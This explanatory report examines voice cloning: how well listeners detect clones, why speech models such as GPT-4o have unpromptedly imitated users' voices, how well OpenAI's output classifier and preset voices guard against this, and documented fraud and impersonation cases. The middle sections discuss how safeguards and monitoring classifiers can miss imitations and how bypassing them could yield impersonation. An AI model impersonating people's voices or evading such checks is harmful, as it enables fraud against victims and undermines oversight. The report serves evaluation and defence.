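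Players' accuracy on generated speech had hardly changed since a similar game in 2021, but their accuracy on real speech had fallen from 72.7 to 64.1 percent. Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust genuine recordings. That is plausible, but some of the real clips in the new game came from collections that didn't exist in 2021, so the clips themselves may explain part of the fall. The players had also chosen a game about spotting fakes, which probably made them more suspicious.

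Careful editing can remove most of the cues listeners use to spot a clone. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, cloned 40 voices with ElevenLabs from about four minutes of speech each. They removed breaths and background noise from both the clones and the real recordings, and regenerated clones that had obvious flaws. Fifty listeners found that the clones could sound as real as the human voices, but not more real. A fraudster can also choose the best of several attempts when preparing a voicemail, but not when speaking live.

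### Listeners who know the voice

People do much better with their own voices. Zhong and colleagues cite an accuracy of 87 percent from *When Text-to-Speech Speaks in Your Voice* (2026) by Sanchez, Zhong and colleagues, presented at a conference on conversational interfaces. Zhong and Ross worked on both papers.

This figure is not directly comparable with VIPBench's 59 percent, because the participants were separating real recordings from synthetic ones, not judging whether two clips had the same speaker. They also knew how they themselves would say a sentence, an advantage that even a close relative lacks. They may also have remembered making the real recordings, if those were recent.

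Listeners don't reliably detect a clone of a voice they know. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026), researchers cloned the voice of a university professor whom the participants knew, and only 37 percent of the answers correctly identified the clone. Participants could also answer "no idea", which may have lowered the score. Results were more mixed in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), where participants watched an animated character speak in the cloned voice of someone they knew. Many recognised the person but commented on how the voice differed from the original.

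The effect of familiarity may also vary with the task. In a pilot experiment, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels*) had listeners identify the intonation of sentences in real and converted voices. They found that familiarity with the speaker contributed differently for the two kinds of speech. Nobody has yet tested relatives on anything like VIPBench's scale, so it is unclear how much better they would do than strangers.

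### What the tests say about a phone call

A person who answers the phone has to compare the voice with a memory rather than a reference recording. The caller usually gives a name and a reason for calling before the listener has thought about the voice. But listeners in the experiments gave the voice their full attention, and in the real-or-fake tests they knew that fakes were common. Barrington and colleagues therefore expect people to be easier to fool outside the laboratory.

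Few experiments have used realistic conditions, and none of the studies described here used a phone line to play listeners clones of people they knew. A traditional phone line carries frequencies only up to about 3,400 hertz, while VIPBench's audio could contain frequencies up to 8,000. Losing the upper range could hide a clone's flaws, but it also removes some of what identifies a speaker, so it is hard to predict the effect on either question. The Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand Than Human Voices* (2026) describes research in which people understood clones better than human speech in noisy conditions, so clones should be easy to follow on a bad line.

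The experiment closest to a scam call used generic synthetic voices, not clones. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people heard the first 10 to 15 seconds of four fraud scripts, such as a false bank warning and a lottery win. Two men and two synthetic voices from the company Play.ht each performed two of the scripts, once calmly and once urgently. The listeners labelled only 37.5 percent of the clips correctly.

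Bhatti and colleagues call this worse than chance, but they counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, so the comparison with 50 percent is unfair. In their separate analysis of hits and false alarms, which is more informative, listeners showed almost no ability to tell the two kinds of voice apart. "Human" was the most common answer for all four urgent synthetic clips and for two of the four calm ones. Urgency may have made the voices more believable, but eight clips are far too few to establish that.

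The listeners' explanations show that the scenario can influence their judgement. Some labelled the voice as AI, whatever it sounded like, because they assumed that banks use automated callers. Others took "um" and small stumbles as signs of a person, although Bhatti and colleagues had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both kinds of voice. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) likewise concludes that prior information, preconceptions and audio quality can shift results.

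Mild distraction seems to have little effect on how well listeners spot a clone. Gohsen and colleagues cloned four newsreaders and asked 30 people to tell the clones from real recordings. In some trials, participants also watched a stream of digits and pressed a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. Accuracy was 68 percent without the digit task and 66 percent with it, a difference that could easily be chance. It rose to 75 percent when the clips accompanied news footage, but that part always came last, so practice may have helped. Most participants found the digit task no harder than listening alone, so the study is weak evidence of how well a frightened parent who believes a child is in danger would do.

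Barrington and colleagues suggest that suspicious listeners ask open-ended questions to keep the caller talking. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy at telling real voices from generated ones was 76.7 percent for unscripted speech and 56.7 percent for scripted speech, though the difference was not statistically significant. However, the unscripted clones were reading transcripts, and the listeners couldn't ask them anything. A fraudster who converts their own voice live can answer open-ended questions naturally, so asking something only the real person could answer is a better test than judging how the reply sounds.

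## Why do conversational models imitate users unasked, and what stops them?

Conversational models have occasionally replied in a copy of the user's voice, although nobody had asked for a clone or supplied a reference recording. The ability behind zero-shot cloning probably also causes this. A model that takes in and produces speech in one network predicts the next stretch of sound from what came before, and in a conversation much of that is the user talking.

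### How the user's voice can reach the answer

VALL-E clones a voice by continuing a recording of it. In a conversation, the most likely continuation also depends on whose turn it is. The assistant should speak once the user has finished a question, but a user who pauses mid-sentence will usually carry on. A model that mistakes a finished question for a pause may generate the user's next words, and do so in the user's voice because that voice fits them best. OpenAI reported the unasked imitation but did not explain it, so this explanation is an inference from how such models work.

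Some newer models are full-duplex, meaning that they process incoming speech while producing their own. They often keep the two sides of the conversation in separate channels. *F-Actor* (Züfle, Klejch and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with eight output layers. Four predict the next codes of the user's speech and four predict the model's own, and only the model's own codes are turned into sound. Only the separation of the channels keeps such a model's predictions of the user's speech from being heard.

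On average, F-Actor matched its assigned voice equally well whether or not it was trained to predict the user's side of the conversation as well as its own. Züfle and colleagues trained both versions, and each scored 0.54 for similarity to the assigned voice. These averages could still hide occasional slips.

Poorly separated training data could also teach a model to mix the voices. Most recorded conversations have only a single track, so developers use software to split them into one track per speaker. *Kezek* (2026), which presents a tool for this, warns that if one person's voice leaks onto the other's track, the model learns to treat its own channel as containing both speakers.

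There is good evidence that the user's identity gets deep into these networks. In *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, Kuzmin, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained speaker verification software on the internal numbers of two models instead of on sound. The software had an equal error rate (EER) of 6.4 percent on Moshi, an open full-duplex model, with similar rates in every layer the team tested. On SALM-Duplex, the rate was 28.5 percent. SALM-Duplex takes in speech through a network first trained for speech recognition, which requires the words but can discard much of the information about the speaker. When the team replaced that network with one designed to reconstruct sound, the rate fell to 11.2 percent.

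The model therefore contains information it could use to imitate a speaker, especially when its input stage preserves sound in detail. But Kuzmin and colleagues tested whether software could identify the speaker, not whether the models ever copied one.

### GPT-4o

The first detailed public account of unasked imitation is OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, a safety report published in August 2024. GPT-4o handles text, images and sound in a single network. In rare cases during testing, it unintentionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI published no count or rate. The Decoder's *GPT-4o's unexpected party trick* describes an example in which the model shouted "No!" and then continued in a voice similar to the user's.

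People who hear such a copy are usually hearing their own voice, so the slip is more unsettling than useful to a fraudster. But it shows that the model can pick up a voice from an ordinary conversation. Someone who got past the safeguards could play it a recording of another person to get it to imitate that person's voice.

The assistant's normal voice depends on the model's ability to copy voices, so OpenAI could not just remove it. The system message, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, includes a sample of the chosen voice for the model to copy. Once the user speaks, the model has two voices it could copy and has to keep to the first. OpenAI therefore trained it further on ideal answers that were always in the voice from the system message. The company made the available voices with actors and allows no others.

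A second safeguard is a separate classifier that checks the audio as the model generates it. If the speaker doesn't match the chosen voice, the classifier blocks the audio and the system ends the conversation.

### What the classifier's figures mean

OpenAI reports a precision of 0.96 for English conversations and 0.95 for other languages, with a recall of 1.0 for both. The two measures are:

precision = correct alarms / all alarms

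recall = correct alarms / all real deviations

In the test, the classifier missed no cases. About 4 in 100 of its alarms were false in English, and about 5 in 100 in other languages.

Precision depends on how common deviations are, so it may be very different in use than in the test. If OpenAI tested 1,000 deviations and 1,000 normal clips, and the classifier caught every deviation, a precision of 0.96 would mean about 42 false alarms (1,000/1,042 is 0.96). If only one in 1,000 real conversations contains a deviation, the same classifier would raise about 42 false alarms for every correct one, and its precision would be about 2 percent. OpenAI did not publish the mix of clips, so the real figure could be much better. The company acknowledges that it ends more conversations than may be necessary when people speak languages other than English.

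A perfect recall also needs a sample size. If the classifier misses a share p of deviations, the chance that it catches n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with no misses, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

OpenAI does not say how many clips it tested. With 100 clips, the true miss rate could be as high as 3 percent, and with 1,000 it could be as high as 0.3 percent.

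The test result also depends on the kind of clip. OpenAI tested clips of other preset voices, recordings of various people, and clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt. Only the last kind resembles the failure that the classifier is supposed to stop. The hardest case is probably a user who sounds much like the chosen preset voice, and OpenAI did not report how many of those it tested. It also claims to catch 100 percent of "meaningful deviations" without defining "meaningful".

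It is also unclear how quickly the classifier reacts. Any such classifier needs some audio to identify the voice, so a user may hear the start of an imitation before it stops.

### Keeping the user's voice away from the output

Older voice assistants, including the original ChatGPT Voice, could not imitate a user's voice by mistake, because a separate model produced the speech and received only text. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), this arrangement was slow, and information could get lost between models.

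NVIDIA's *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026), an open full-duplex model, keeps some of this separation. One part takes in the user's speech and generates the answer as text. A separately trained decoder turns the text into speech, using a three-second reference recording. The decoder receives the text, along with signals to start, wait or stop, but has no user audio to copy. It also can't respond to the user's tone, except through what the first part puts into the text.

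Another option is to disguise the user's voice before the model receives it. Kuzmin and colleagues did this to protect privacy, using software that anonymises the voice during the conversation. With Moshi, the EER rose from 6.4 to 36.9 percent (50 percent is chance). The delay before Moshi's first response grew from 0.50 to 0.72 seconds, and an automated score for the quality of its text answers fell from 0.50 to 0.39. If a model started imitating the user despite this filter, it would presumably copy the disguised voice, but the team didn't test this.

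### A closed set of voices

In January 2026, Züfle and colleagues presented F-Actor, a model trained on about 2,000 hours of synthetic conversations with only 52 speakers. The user selects a voice through a speaker embedding computed from five seconds of speech. The team used only those 52 speakers in training and evaluation to try to prevent people from using the model for cloning or impersonation. They also expect the synthetic training data to make the output sound somewhat artificial, and therefore less convincing as a real person.

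This safeguard is plausible because a model trained on only 52 speakers should be much less likely to learn to copy new voices. But the team released the model and its training code, and anyone can compute an embedding of a different person. Züfle and colleagues did not report what happens when the model is given one. Someone with enough recordings could also train it on more voices.

F-Actor's copies of its own 52 speakers are moderately close. They scored 0.54 for similarity, against 0.62 for the reference dialogues and 0.35 when the team deliberately compared speech with the wrong speaker. The team also tested whether the voice changed during a conversation by measuring the distance between each speaker's first and last segments. The best versions scored 0.61, close to the reference dialogues' 0.62. However, two different speakers scored only 0.75, so a steady voice and a complete change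 of speaker differ little on this measure.

### When the voice drifts

A model can also lose its assigned voice without taking on the user's. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* reports a test of the speech decoder alone over four consecutive turns. For voices outside its training data, similarity to the target speaker fell from 0.757 in the first turn to 0.685 in the fourth. Real recordings scored 0.830, so the gap between the copy and a real recording doubled. For voices in the training data, similarity hardly changed, from 0.785 to 0.778. The words stayed clear throughout, with error rates of about 2 percent.

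The decoder doesn't receive the user's voice, so that voice can't have caused this drift. NVIDIA attributes the drift mainly to zero-shot cloning, which is consistent with the difference between new and familiar voices. Besides safety, developers therefore have a practical reason to prefer preset voices.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) tested four open models, each in 90 simulated conversations meant to last ten minutes. It compared the voice in each minute with the voice in the first. Similarity declined gradually in Moshi and PersonaPlex, and mostly in the last two or three minutes in Raon-SpeechChat. It stayed fairly stable in MiniCPM-o 4.5, but that model became slow to answer and often stopped responding.

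Voice drift was often part of a wider breakdown. In the final minute, almost none of the words that PersonaPlex and Raon-SpeechChat spoke matched the text the models had generated. Kim, Lee and colleagues reduced the problem by training models to behave in long conversations as they do in short ones, and by compressing the older part of the conversation. Together, these changes cut the decline in speech content and voice consistency by 71 to 96 percent in the three modified models.

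Long speech makes the voice drift even without a second speaker. *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* (2026) reports that, in generated speech of up to about an hour, likeness to the target voice weakened before word accuracy did.

Drift complicates any check on the output. A classifier that allows only small changes in the assistant's voice will end harmless conversations in which the voice has drifted, but one that allows large changes may miss an imitation of a user who sounds similar. None of these drift tests measured whether the voice had moved towards the user's, although that would have taken little more than comparing it with the user's speech as well.

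### Requests for a celebrity's voice

A user who asks for a celebrity's voice may supply only a name, in which case the model has no recording to continue and has to rely on what it learned about that voice in training. To refuse, the model has to recognize what the user wants. When a model imitates a user unasked, there is no request to refuse, so the developer has to prevent the imitation in training or detect it in the audio.

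Preset voices mainly address deliberate impersonation, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents* (2025) gives this as their purpose in the company's developer service. They limit which voices a customer can select, but the user's speech still enters the model and could influence the output.

They also do not rule out impressions. OpenAI advertises that developers can tell gpt-realtime to speak "empathetically in a French accent". A preset voice could presumably imitate some of a politician's accent and rhythm in the same way while keeping its own timbre. A check based on speaker embeddings, which represent rhythm poorly, might not detect the imitation. OpenAI has not described how its classifier compares voices.

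OpenAI reports that GPT-4o correctly declined to identify a speaker from their voice in 98 percent of test cases, up from 83 percent for an early version. These figures don't measure how often it would decline to imitate a voice.

### What developers have reported since

OpenAI's later documents give less detail about unauthorised voices than the 2024 report. GPT-Live, the full-duplex model behind ChatGPT Voice since July 2026, uses nine preset voices in ChatGPT. OpenAI says it has safeguards against imitating a real person's voice but doesn't describe them.

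OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that testers tried to make GPT-Live impersonate people. They tested the model without the product's safeguards, and OpenAI concluded that its handling of voice cloning and impersonation was "policy-compliant by default". The company published no scores for this, though it did for sexual content, self-harm and several other subjects.

That is encouraging about deliberate requests, but it is weak evidence about rare, unrequested imitation. If a model imitates its user in one of every 10,000 conversations, a team that holds 300 conversations has only about a 3 percent chance of observing it.

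OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), which announced GPT-Realtime-2, describes classifiers for harmful content and rules against deception but doesn't mention unauthorised voices. In September, OpenAI gave developers more voices to choose from and began inviting requests for custom ones (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026).

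Google's cards for live speech models give no figures either. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) lists six kinds of harmful content that its policies cover, such as harassment and dangerous instructions, and voice imitation is not among them. For risks and safeguards, it refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. Either company may have run unpublished tests.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) warns that the live translation model's voice may shift after long pauses, and that the model may keep using one voice when several people speak in quick succession. Another version, the *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card*, adds that a voice may change gender. A listener could therefore hear one person's words in a voice that suggests someone else, even though nobody intended an impersonation.

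As of December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a test of how often these products slip into a user's voice. The benchmarks that Kim, Lee and colleagues review cover interruptions, turn-taking, instructions, safe answers and tool use, but not unasked imitation. Researchers could run a basic test fairly easily by playing recorded speakers to an assistant and comparing each answer with both the preset voice and the speaker's. They would need about 3,000 conversations without a slip to show with 95 percent confidence that slips occur in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

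## What harm has voice cloning done, and how well is it counted?

Fraud gets most of the attention, but people have also used cloned voices to mislead voters, harass actors and replace them at work. Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026) sorted these harms into a taxonomy in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*.

The researchers searched four incident databases for reports that combined a word like "voice" with a word like "clone" or "deepfake". They found 734 incidents and kept 569 after reading each one. They also collected 2,221 Reddit posts and comments from September and October 2025, and used a web form to ask people in the United States about their own experiences. The form received 1,067 reports from only 187 people, 96 of them voice actors.

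The taxonomy has six categories, divided into 22 subcategories and 82 specific risks.

| Category | Example from the data |
|---|---|
| Privacy, safety and data protection | Trolls post videos that combine actors' cloned voices with home addresses and racist abuse |
| Authentication, cybersecurity and espionage | Job applicants disguise their voices in remote interviews to get into company systems |
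| Information integrity | Viral videos carry fake audio of the footballer Lionel Messi endorsing a candidate for president of Argentina |
| Individual rights, labour and commerce | A game company clones an actor instead of hiring her for another session |
| Platform governance | People stop believing genuine recordings because any recording could be fake |
| Psychological and social harm | An actor leaves Twitter after a clone of her voice sets off online harassment |

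Sharma and colleagues warn that the taxonomy doesn't measure how common or severe these harms are. Counting its entries would also be misleading, because about half the people who sent in direct reports were voice actors, and some reports describe what a person feared rather than what had happened. In other entries, it is doubtful that a synthetic voice played any part. For example, one FBI warning in the data concerns criminals who posed as Chinese police to extort money from Chinese students in the United States. Sharma and colleagues describe a spoofed first contact, false credentials and round-the-clock video monitoring, none of which requires a cloned voice.

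Meta, Google and OpenAI, which all develop speech models, support Sharma's current work, according to the conference page for Sharma and Dudas's June 2026 talk, *V.O.I.C.E* (2026). The paper nonetheless proposes that companies selling voice generation should pay part of that revenue into a fund for repairing the damage.

Sharma and colleagues describe how the risks of voice cloning differ between public figures, voice actors and other people. Politicians and celebrities have hours of speech online, and their well-known names, faces and life stories make an impersonation more convincing. They also have lawyers, and platforms tend to listen to them. Voice actors have plenty of audio online but less money and influence, and a company may also train a model on their recordings and stop hiring them. Other people may have almost no audio online, but a scammer can phone them and record the answer.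 Sharma and colleagues base this on individual cases and a reading of US and European rules. They did not measure how often each group gets a fake removed.

### A kidnapping that never happened

One morning in May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He played a panicked voice that sounded like her daughter's, saying that she loved her mother and was scared. Then he cut off the sound and ordered Del Mastro to get dressed and leave the house.

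Del Mastro followed the man's instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several locations, according to Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*. The man then told her that he would release her daughter at a grocery store. When Del Mastro couldn't find her daughter there, she phoned her and learned that her daughter had been at work the whole time.

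Del Mastro had no doubt that the voice was her daughter's, and her recognition is the only evidence of cloning in Arshad's account. The voice may well have been cloned, but crying distorts a voice so much that a terrified mother might have mistaken another woman's for her daughter's. A few sobbed sentences are also easier to fake than a conversation, whatever the method.

### A voicemail from the sheriff's office

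In October 2026, scammers left a voicemail for a resident of Osceola County, Florida, in the voice of Steve Moser, an officer in the county sheriff's office. It was part of a scheme in which callers threaten people with a fake arrest warrant. Sheriff Chris Blackmon told the local station News6 that the scammers had cloned Moser's voice and were using his picture too, as Cole (2026) reported in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice*. (Cole calls Moser the sheriff, but News6 describes him as a captain, which fits better with Blackmon's title.)

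This claim is easier to check than Del Mastro's because Moser's colleagues know how he sounds and an analyst can examine the voicemail. But so far, the sheriff's statement is the only public evidence that software produced it.

Cole cites jury duty and arrest warrant scams in Georgia and Pennsylvania as part of the same spreading pattern. The reports from those states don't explicitly mention cloning. They say only that the callers sometimes matched local officers in voice and tone, which a person could do without cloning, for example by studying press conferences.

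### Chief executives and their lawyers

The largest documented losses come from fraud on companies. In February 2026, Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Carlo Messina, the chief executive of its parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. The sender asked for urgent help with a transaction abroad. Someone who seemed to be a senior partner at a prominent law firm then phoned to confirm the request. The callers had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice, according to two unnamed sources cited in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026).

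Molesini told his finance department to make the transfers, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong, and €95 million left the bank. Fideuram soon noticed irregularities, and authorities in China, Portugal and Italy helped recover about €53 million. About €36 million is still missing, which leaves about €6 million unexplained. Both banks declined to comment.

According to the French article *Des escrocs ont utilisé un deepfake vocal généré par IA*, the fraudsters backed up the cloned voice with 11 forged documents, and the request itself arrived as text from the most senior person in the group.

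In November 2026, prosecutors in New York announced charges over a scheme that worked in much the same way (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence*, 2026). The indictment alleges that Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit used AI between July 2024 and February 2026 to impersonate company executives and lawyers at large firms (ABC News, *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs, defrauding companies*, 2026). In the alleged scheme, a fake chief executive would ask an employee for help with a confidential deal and send them to the fake lawyers, who made the deal seem real, and the employee then wired the money.

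Prosecutors put the losses at more than $129 million. The victims include two hospital systems, a British financial technology company that lost $11.6 million and a Florida pet food company that lost $5.2 million. Police arrested the three defendants in Spain and Britain between June and September 2026. In early November they were awaiting extradition, and no court has yet tested the allegations. The indictment refers to imitating a chief executive's "voice or image", so it's unclear how much of the money was lost through voice cloning alone.

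### The New Hampshire robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a recorded call in a copy of Joe Biden's voice. It told them to save their votes for November, although voting in the primary would not have stopped them from voting in the general election. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, admitted commissioning the call and said he wanted to warn people about AI. Paul Carpenter, a magician Kramer hired to make the recording, told NBC News that it took less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar.

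The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US phone services, fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. Lingo Telecom, which had transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire also charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it, and that the recording never gave Biden's name. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all charges.

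Unlike in most cases, the people who made the fake have explained how they did it, which confirms that the voice was synthetic. Its effect on the election is much less clear. Biden won the primary easily, even as a write-in candidate.

### Performers who compete with their own voices

The Scottish voice actor Gayanne Potter says that the train operator ScotRail used her voice in AI-generated announcements without her proper consent. By her account, she made the recordings in 2021 for the speech company ReadSpeaker and understood that they were for accessibility and e-learning software. ReadSpeaker has said that it addressed her concerns with her lawyer. The harm falls on Potter rather than on the passengers, because a customer who can license a copy of her voice has less reason to hire her.

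Another actor told Sharma and colleagues that the company behind a well-known game she had acted in cloned her voice instead of hiring her for "pick-ups", the short sessions for which studios normally bring actors back to replace faulty lines. She has started legal proceedings. Two American actors have sued the voice company Lovo over clones of their voices. Actors' unions have negotiated terms for members to license voice replicas for payment, though some actors fear that even licensed replicas will reduce the work available.

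Fraud statistics don't cover such cases, since nobody tricked the actors into sending money. They also leave out the case of Eric Eiswert, a school principal in the Baltimore area. Police arrested the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, on suspicion of cloning Eiswert's voice to make him appear to say racist and antisemitic things. Sharma and colleagues class this as a risk to physical safety as well as to reputation, because angry listeners can threaten the person they think they heard.

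### What the official figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects complaints about online crime from the public. Its report for 2025 was the first in nearly 25 years with a section on AI, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. PPC Land, a publication about online advertising, reports that 22,364 complaints mentioned AI and that the people who filed them lost $893 million. That is 2.2 percent of all complaints and 4.3 percent of all losses.

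IC3 staff label a complaint as AI-related only if the person filing it mentions AI. The label covers cloned voices, faked videos, invented dating profiles and chatbots that write emails. The table compares the AI-related losses with the overall losses in IC3's list of the ten costliest crime types, which has no line for AI or voice cloning.

| Crime type | Losses in complaints that mention AI | All losses | Share |
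|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3 billion | 1% |
| Tech and customer support | $19 million | $2.1 billion | 1% |
| Confidence and romance | $19 million | $929 million | 2% |
| Personal data breach | $19 million | $1.3 billion | 1% |
| Employment | almost $13 million | $363 million | 4% |

The only published amount specific to cloned voices is for "distress scams", in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims claimed losses of more than $5 million, about 0.6 percent of the AI total. Criminals also use cloned voices in fake investment endorsements and in business email compromise, a fraud that usually starts with a message from a fake executive. The FBI doesn't separate losses to cloned voices in these frauds from losses to other uses of AI.

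The FBI believes the AI figures may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. It cites the gap between the $632 million attributed to AI-related investment fraud and the $8.6 billion for all investment fraud as proof that many victims don't realise AI may be involved. The gap doesn't prove this, because it would be the same if most investment fraudsters hadn't used AI.

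The New York indictment is better evidence of undercounting. If the alleged losses of $129 million were spread evenly over 20 months, about $77 million fell in 2025. The FBI recorded only $30 million in losses from AI-related business email compromise that year in total. Some of the victims were outside the United States and may never have complained to the FBI, and the losses may have been uneven. Even so, several companies probably either didn't recognise the AI or didn't mention it.

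The data on age also suggest that the AI label depends on who files the complaint. People aged 60 and over filed 20 percent of all complaints but only 14 percent of those that mention AI. Criminals may use AI on them less often, or older victims may be less likely to suspect it. Their reported losses are still high. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, puts them at $352 million, or 39 percent of all losses in complaints that mention AI.

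The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, counted $7.9 billion in investment scam losses in 2025, according to AARP, which is close to the FBI's total. The FTC sorts impostor scams by whom the fraudster claimed to be, such as a relative, a company or a government agency, but not by whether a cloned voice was used. Victims can complain to both the FTC and the FBI, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice.

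### Where the popular figures come from

Surveys can reach people who never complain to the authorities. Arshad cites one by Gallup and the non-profit Stop Scams Alliance. It estimates that 15 million American adults lost a total of about $68 billion to scams in 2025. That total is more than three times what people reported to the FBI. AI or a deepfake played a part in 12 percent of the scams respondents described.

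If each victim described one scam, that would be about 1.8 million people, or 80 times the number of AI-related complaints to the FBI. The comparison is rough because the FBI also counts complaints from companies and people who lost nothing. The 12 percent covers AI of every kind, so it isn't an estimate for voice cloning alone.

Many articles, including Arshad's, repeat the claim that three seconds of audio are enough to clone a voice with an 85 percent match to the speaker. Both numbers come from tests by McAfee, which sells anti-scam software. Three seconds is realistic, since VALL-E used a clip of that length. The 85 percent figure means little without knowing which encoder was used to measure it, and it is not the share of people a clone would fool.

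McAfee is also the source of the claim that one person in four has experienced a voice cloning scam. In 2023 it surveyed about 7,000 adults in seven countries. One in ten said it had happened to them, and another 15 percent said it had happened to somebody they knew. Several friends and relatives can report the same scam, so the combined figure doesn't measure how many people were targeted themselves. That share was at most 10 percent, and even this figure depends on respondents' judgement that the voice was a clone.

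### Missed clones and false alarms

Victims often keep quiet because they are embarrassed or don't expect to get the money back. Companies have other reasons too, such as protecting their reputation. Fideuram lost its €95 million in February 2026, Molesini resigned in March for what he called personal reasons, and the story came out only in September.

Counts can also be too high, because people blame AI for calls that may not have involved it. TechRadar's *'It 100% sounded just like her'* (2026) quotes a man who answered a call from a woman who sounded like his wife. She said she had forgotten her wallet and needed his credit card to pay for petrol, but his wife was at home with him and drives an electric car. He noticed a strange cadence and suspected a voice filter, because he thought the replies came too fast for AI. Fast replies don't rule AI out, because live voice conversion can add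 a delay of as little as a few hundredths of a second. But he didn't record the call, and the caller could equally have been a stranger with a similar voice on a bad line.

Listening tests give an idea of how unreliable such judgements are. In the 2024 experiment by Barrington and colleagues, the typical listener labelled 60.8 percent of clones as generated, but also 32.6 percent of real recordings. Suppose that 5 percent of scam calls use a clone and that victims judge as those listeners did. The share of calls that victims blame on AI is then:

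0.05 × 0.608 + 0.95 × 0.326 = 0.030 + 0.310 = 0.340

Only 0.030 of this 0.340, or 9 percent, would be real clones. Victims would also miss about two in five clones. People answering the phone at home probably suspect AI less readily than volunteers in an experiment about it, so they would raise fewer false alarms and miss more clones. The FBI's AI count could therefore leave out most cloned voices and still include many complaints that wrongly attribute the voice to AI. Nobody knows which error is larger, and collecting more complaints of the same kind won't show which. Police and journalists could help by stating, for each case, what evidence they have that the voice was synthetic.

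### What cloning adds to an old fraud

Fraudsters posed on the phone as jailed grandchildren or hurried chief executives long before software could copy a voice. Cloning could make these frauds cheaper to run, more believable or able to reach more victims, and the evidence is stronger for some of these effects than for others.

The evidence is strongest for cost. Carpenter spent a dollar on a recording good enough to imitate a president, and some capable cloning models are free to download. Criminals still pay for better work. Sharma and colleagues cite the security company Kaspersky, which found high-quality synthetic audio and video on sale in underground markets for $300 to $20,000 a minute. Even the highest price is small compared with the amounts in the company cases.

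Cloning should also let fraudsters impersonate more people, because a human mimic can do only a few voices well. According to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*, scammers who fake a relative's distress have gone from posing as grandchildren to also posing as other relatives and friends. Cloning could explain this change, but they may have changed the script for other reasons, and the grandchild scam often worked even when the caller didn't sound much like the grandchild.

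The evidence on credibility is mostly indirect. In experiments, listeners who don't know the speaker accept a clone as that person's voice nearly as often as they accept a second real recording. Kimberly Hyun, who studies voice and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that people become less wary when a voice's timbre resembles that of someone they know. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong suspected a phishing attempt, then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like colleagues but were all fake. He put his doubts aside and paid out about $25.6 million, though the video may have persuaded him as much as the voices did.

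No published study appears to have compared how much money the same scam makes with and without a cloned voice. Without that comparison, a large loss in a case that involved a cloned voice can't be attributed to the cloning. Even without the clone, the message, the documents and an unfamiliar lawyer's voice might have persuaded Molesini to approve the transfers.

### Code words and calling back

Hyun recommends that families agree on a code word that only they know. They then don't have to judge the voice, and a fraudster can't learn the word from recordings of a person's speech unless someone has said it in one. But a frightened parent has to remember to ask for the word, and a caller can claim that the daughter is too upset to answer.

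Anyone who gets such a call can check it without any preparation by hanging up and dialing the relative's usual number, or by having someone else dial it while the caller is still talking. Del Mastro's ordeal ended as soon as she phoned her daughter, but she had been kept too busy to do so for five hours.

Companies need to be stricter about where the phone number comes from. Molesini did receive a second call confirming the transaction, but the fraudsters made it. In the New York case, the fake chief executive allegedly referred employees to fake lawyers. It is safer for staff to call back on a number already in the company's records, and for a second person to approve large transfers. This rule also has to apply to senior people. At Fideuram the instruction to pay came from the real chairman, so a finance department that checked only whether the instruction was his would have confirmed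 it.

Paying attention to what a caller wants can help expose a fake when the voice and face seem right. Ben Cardin, then chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, took a video call from someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, a Ukrainian diplomatic contact of his. According to Sharma and colleagues, the caller aroused suspicion only by asking politically charged questions about US elections and foreign policy.

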